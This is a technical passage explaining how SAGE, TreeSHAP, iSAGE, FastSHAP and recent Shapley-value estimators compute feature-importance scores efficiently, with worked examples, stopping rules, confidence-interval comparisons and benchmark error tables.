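The hospital model can be a tree that asks about surgery first and then, for surgical patients, about age. If we compare our patient, who is over 70 and has had surgery, with a younger patient who hasn't, the leaves contribute as follows:

| Leaf | Age | Surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
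| No surgery, 2 days | 0 | −2 |
| Surgery, 70 or under, 4 days | −2 | 2 |
| Surgery, over 70, 12 days | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

These totals match the Baseline Shapley scores we found earlier for the same comparison. For a model with many trees, we add up the scores from each tree and average them over the comparison rows. Computation time grows with the number of leaves and rows, and no longer doubles with each new feature.

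The other version of TreeSHAP, which follows both branches when a feature is missing, is meant to approximate conditional removal. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the exact version of this problem is #P-hard, so the algorithm probably can't be made both fast and exact.

Shapley values are additive, so a prediction's values can be computed separately for each tree and row, then summed over trees and averaged over rows. This fails for a nonlinear loss because the loss of a sum of trees isn't the sum of their losses, and because handling the rows separately averages the losses instead of the predictions, which gives different scores.

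For squared error, we could multiply out the square and apply the leaf formula to every pair of terms. But 100 trees with 30 leaves each and 100 comparison rows give 300,000 terms and 45 billion pairs. The log loss can't be multiplied out this way. Lundberg and colleagues therefore used approximate loss scores in their operating-room study.

### The SAGE sampler

SAGE appears to be the most expensive target, because it averages LossSHAP values over a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues avoid most of this cost by never computing an accurate LossSHAP value for any single example. Their sampler repeats these steps:

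1. Draw a labelled example and a random order of the features.
2. Record the loss of the average prediction on that example.
3. Add the next feature in the order, fill in the features still missing from several background rows, average the predictions, and compute the loss.
4. Credit the feature with the fall in loss since the previous step, and go back to step 3 until every feature is present.

The estimated SAGE values are each feature's average credit over all the draws. Suppose the sampler draws the input $(1, -1, 1)$ with a label of 1, and the order $X_3$, $X_1$, $X_2$:

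| | Prediction | Loss | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No features | 0 | 1 | |
| Add $X_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add $X_1$ | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| Add $X_2$ | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

These credits are far from the SAGE values of $-1$, 4 and 0.75 for the same features, but they don't need to be close, because the noise averages out over the draws.

For a fixed total number of orders, sampling one order per example gives the most precise estimate of the average. In the linear model, the exact LossSHAP value of $X_3$ has a standard deviation of 3.5 across examples. The credit from a single random order has a standard deviation of 4.1, only slightly more, because most of the variation comes from the examples. With 10,000 orders and enough data, using one order for each of 10,000 examples gives a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.35 for 100 orders on each of 100 examples.

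In experiments by Covert and colleagues, averaging separate local explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their sampler, a factor roughly in line with the size of the dataset. They ran each local explanation until it converged. They acknowledge that a looser standard would have narrowed the gap, but the local scores would then have been too rough to use on their own. A hospital that already calculates accurate LossSHAP values for monitoring can average them instead of running the sampler.

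The sampler also computes Shapley effects if we replace the label with the model's own prediction and use squared error. For mean absolute SHAP, we can't sample just one order per input, because each SHAP value must be accurate before we take its absolute value. In the example from *The Explanation Game*, feature $A$ has a SHAP value of 0 because its contributions of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ cancel. With one order per input, its absolute contribution is always 0.5, so the average stays at 0.5 however many inputs we use. Computing accurate SHAP values is easy with TreeSHAP but takes a lot of computation for models that require sampling.

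### When to stop

The variance of a SAGE estimate falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the credits for feature $i$, the standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Covert and colleagues stop when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$ of the range of the scores:

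$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\Big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Big)$$

The suggested threshold is $t = 0.01$. In our linear model the scores range from $-1$ to 4, so the sampler stops when the largest standard error falls below 0.05, which is 1% of that range. $X_1$ has the noisiest credits, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so the sampler needs about 26,000 draws. At that point, the interval for $X_3$ is about $-1 \pm 0.05$.

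Because the rule depends on the range of the scores, sampling can stop before the smaller scores are precise when one feature dominates. If the scores ranged from 0 to 100, sampling could stop with a standard error of almost 1, which is too large to tell whether a feature with a score of 0.5 helps. More draws also can't correct the bias from using too few background rows in step 3.

### What do the confidence intervals cover?

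SAGE's intervals measure *sampling error*, which comes from using a limited number of draws. Having a limited number of labelled examples causes a separate error. Suppose we draw 165,000 times from only 100 test examples. The standard error for $X_3$ falls to 0.01, but the resulting narrow interval estimates the score for those 100 examples. That score has a standard error of 0.35 as an estimate of the score for the whole population. If the dataset is much larger than the number of draws, most draws use a new example and the interval accounts for nearly all of both errors.

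Williamson and Feng's intervals for SPVIM, which retrains the model for each coalition, are for the population values. They combine estimates of the variance from sampling coalitions and the variance from limited data, so sampling more coalitions can't by itself make them arbitrarily narrow. The intervals are valid for large datasets, provided that the fitted models approach the best possible ones quickly enough. They require a separate model for every sampled coalition, and the number of sampled coalitions must grow in proportion to the number of examples.

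The two kinds of interval can differ without either being wrong. For $X_3$, an SPVIM interval should contain 0 because the feature carries no information about $Y$, while a SAGE interval should contain $-1$ because our fitted model uses the feature in a way that makes its predictions worse.

### Keeping up with a data stream

Some models keep learning as new data arrive, so their SAGE values change too. Repeating the whole calculation on the most recent examples is slow, and a long window mixes current behaviour with old behaviour. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, instead draw one order for each new example and update a running score:

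$$\hat\phi_t = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the feature's credit on the new example, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the weight on old credits shrinks. Replacement values come from a small store of past rows. Each new row overwrites a random one, so recent rows are more likely to be in the store. For conditional removal, iSAGE trains a decision tree for each feature to predict it from the others, and keeps a separate store at every leaf so it can draw replacements from similar rows.

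A larger $\alpha$ makes the scores respond faster to change but also makes them noisier. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the scores reflect half of any lasting change within 69 examples, but the score of $X_3$ in our linear model has a standard error of 0.29. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the standard error falls to 0.09, but it takes 693 examples to reflect half the change.

### Learning to predict the scores

The methods so far start again for every new prediction they explain. FastSHAP trains a neural network that takes an input and returns all $d$ scores at once. As Beechey and Şimşek describe it, each training step draws an input $x$ and a coalition $S$, and penalises the squared difference between the coalition's value and the sum of its members' predicted scores:

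$$\Big(u_x(S) - u_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

Coalitions are sampled in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights, so a flexible enough network learns the Shapley values without being trained on exact ones. A final step divides any shortfall in the total equally among the features. If the network returned 1.9, −0.5 and 0.8 for our linear model's prediction of 2.5, each score would rise by 0.1, to 2.0, −0.4 and 0.9. This corrects the total but introduces an error of 0.1 in the second score, which was exact before.

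Training a network to estimate the values is worthwhile when there are many inputs to explain. The same approach can handle the loss on one example if the network also receives the label, since the same input has different loss scores for different labels. Training isn't worthwhile for a single set of SAGE values, because the network would be used only once.

### The best estimators of 2025 and 2026

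The newest general-purpose estimators fit more flexible functions than KernelSHAP's additive formula. RegressionMSR (2025) fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition values, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and corrects for the remaining error. OddSHAP (Fumagalli and colleagues) uses boosted trees only to find groups of features that interact strongly, then fits a regression that includes those groups. The regression can leave out groups with an even number of features because, when it is written in a suitable form, their effects cancel between a coalition and its complement.

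Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight models, with about 100 coalition evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the models. The errors are in different units for each model, so they can be compared only within a column.

| | Image classifier | Cancer data | Health survey | Crime data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 16 | 30 | 79 | 101 |
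| Evaluations | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
| Permutation sampling | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.13 |

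On the cancer data, OddSHAP's error is 26 times smaller than that of permutation sampling. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so it would need about 26 times as many to match OddSHAP's error. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features had an even lower error on the cancer data, $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$. On the image classifier, where such interactions matter, that method's error was $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$, higher than that of permutation sampling.

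All these methods choose coalitions without using the results of earlier evaluations. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new coalition for how much it is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the Shapley values. It is designed for targets where a single evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as those that require retraining, but choosing the coalitions can itself be slow. On the crime data, it took 18 hours for 2,048 evaluations.

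*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to less than a minute, partly by using complementary pairs. In tests on 15 models with 13 to 111 features, the new method had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations when results were combined across models, though other estimators did better on a few of the small models. In the best case, it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many evaluations. If each evaluation takes 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time. At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner because ShapleyOG's selection step takes too long.

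Both comparisons cover only explanations of predictions, so they don't show which estimator is best for explaining a loss. For SAGE, these methods would have to average each coalition's loss over the dataset before using it. With 1,000 examples and 100 background rows, that takes 100,000 model runs per coalition. For a model with 20 features, the SAGE sampler could complete about 50 draws with the same number of runs.
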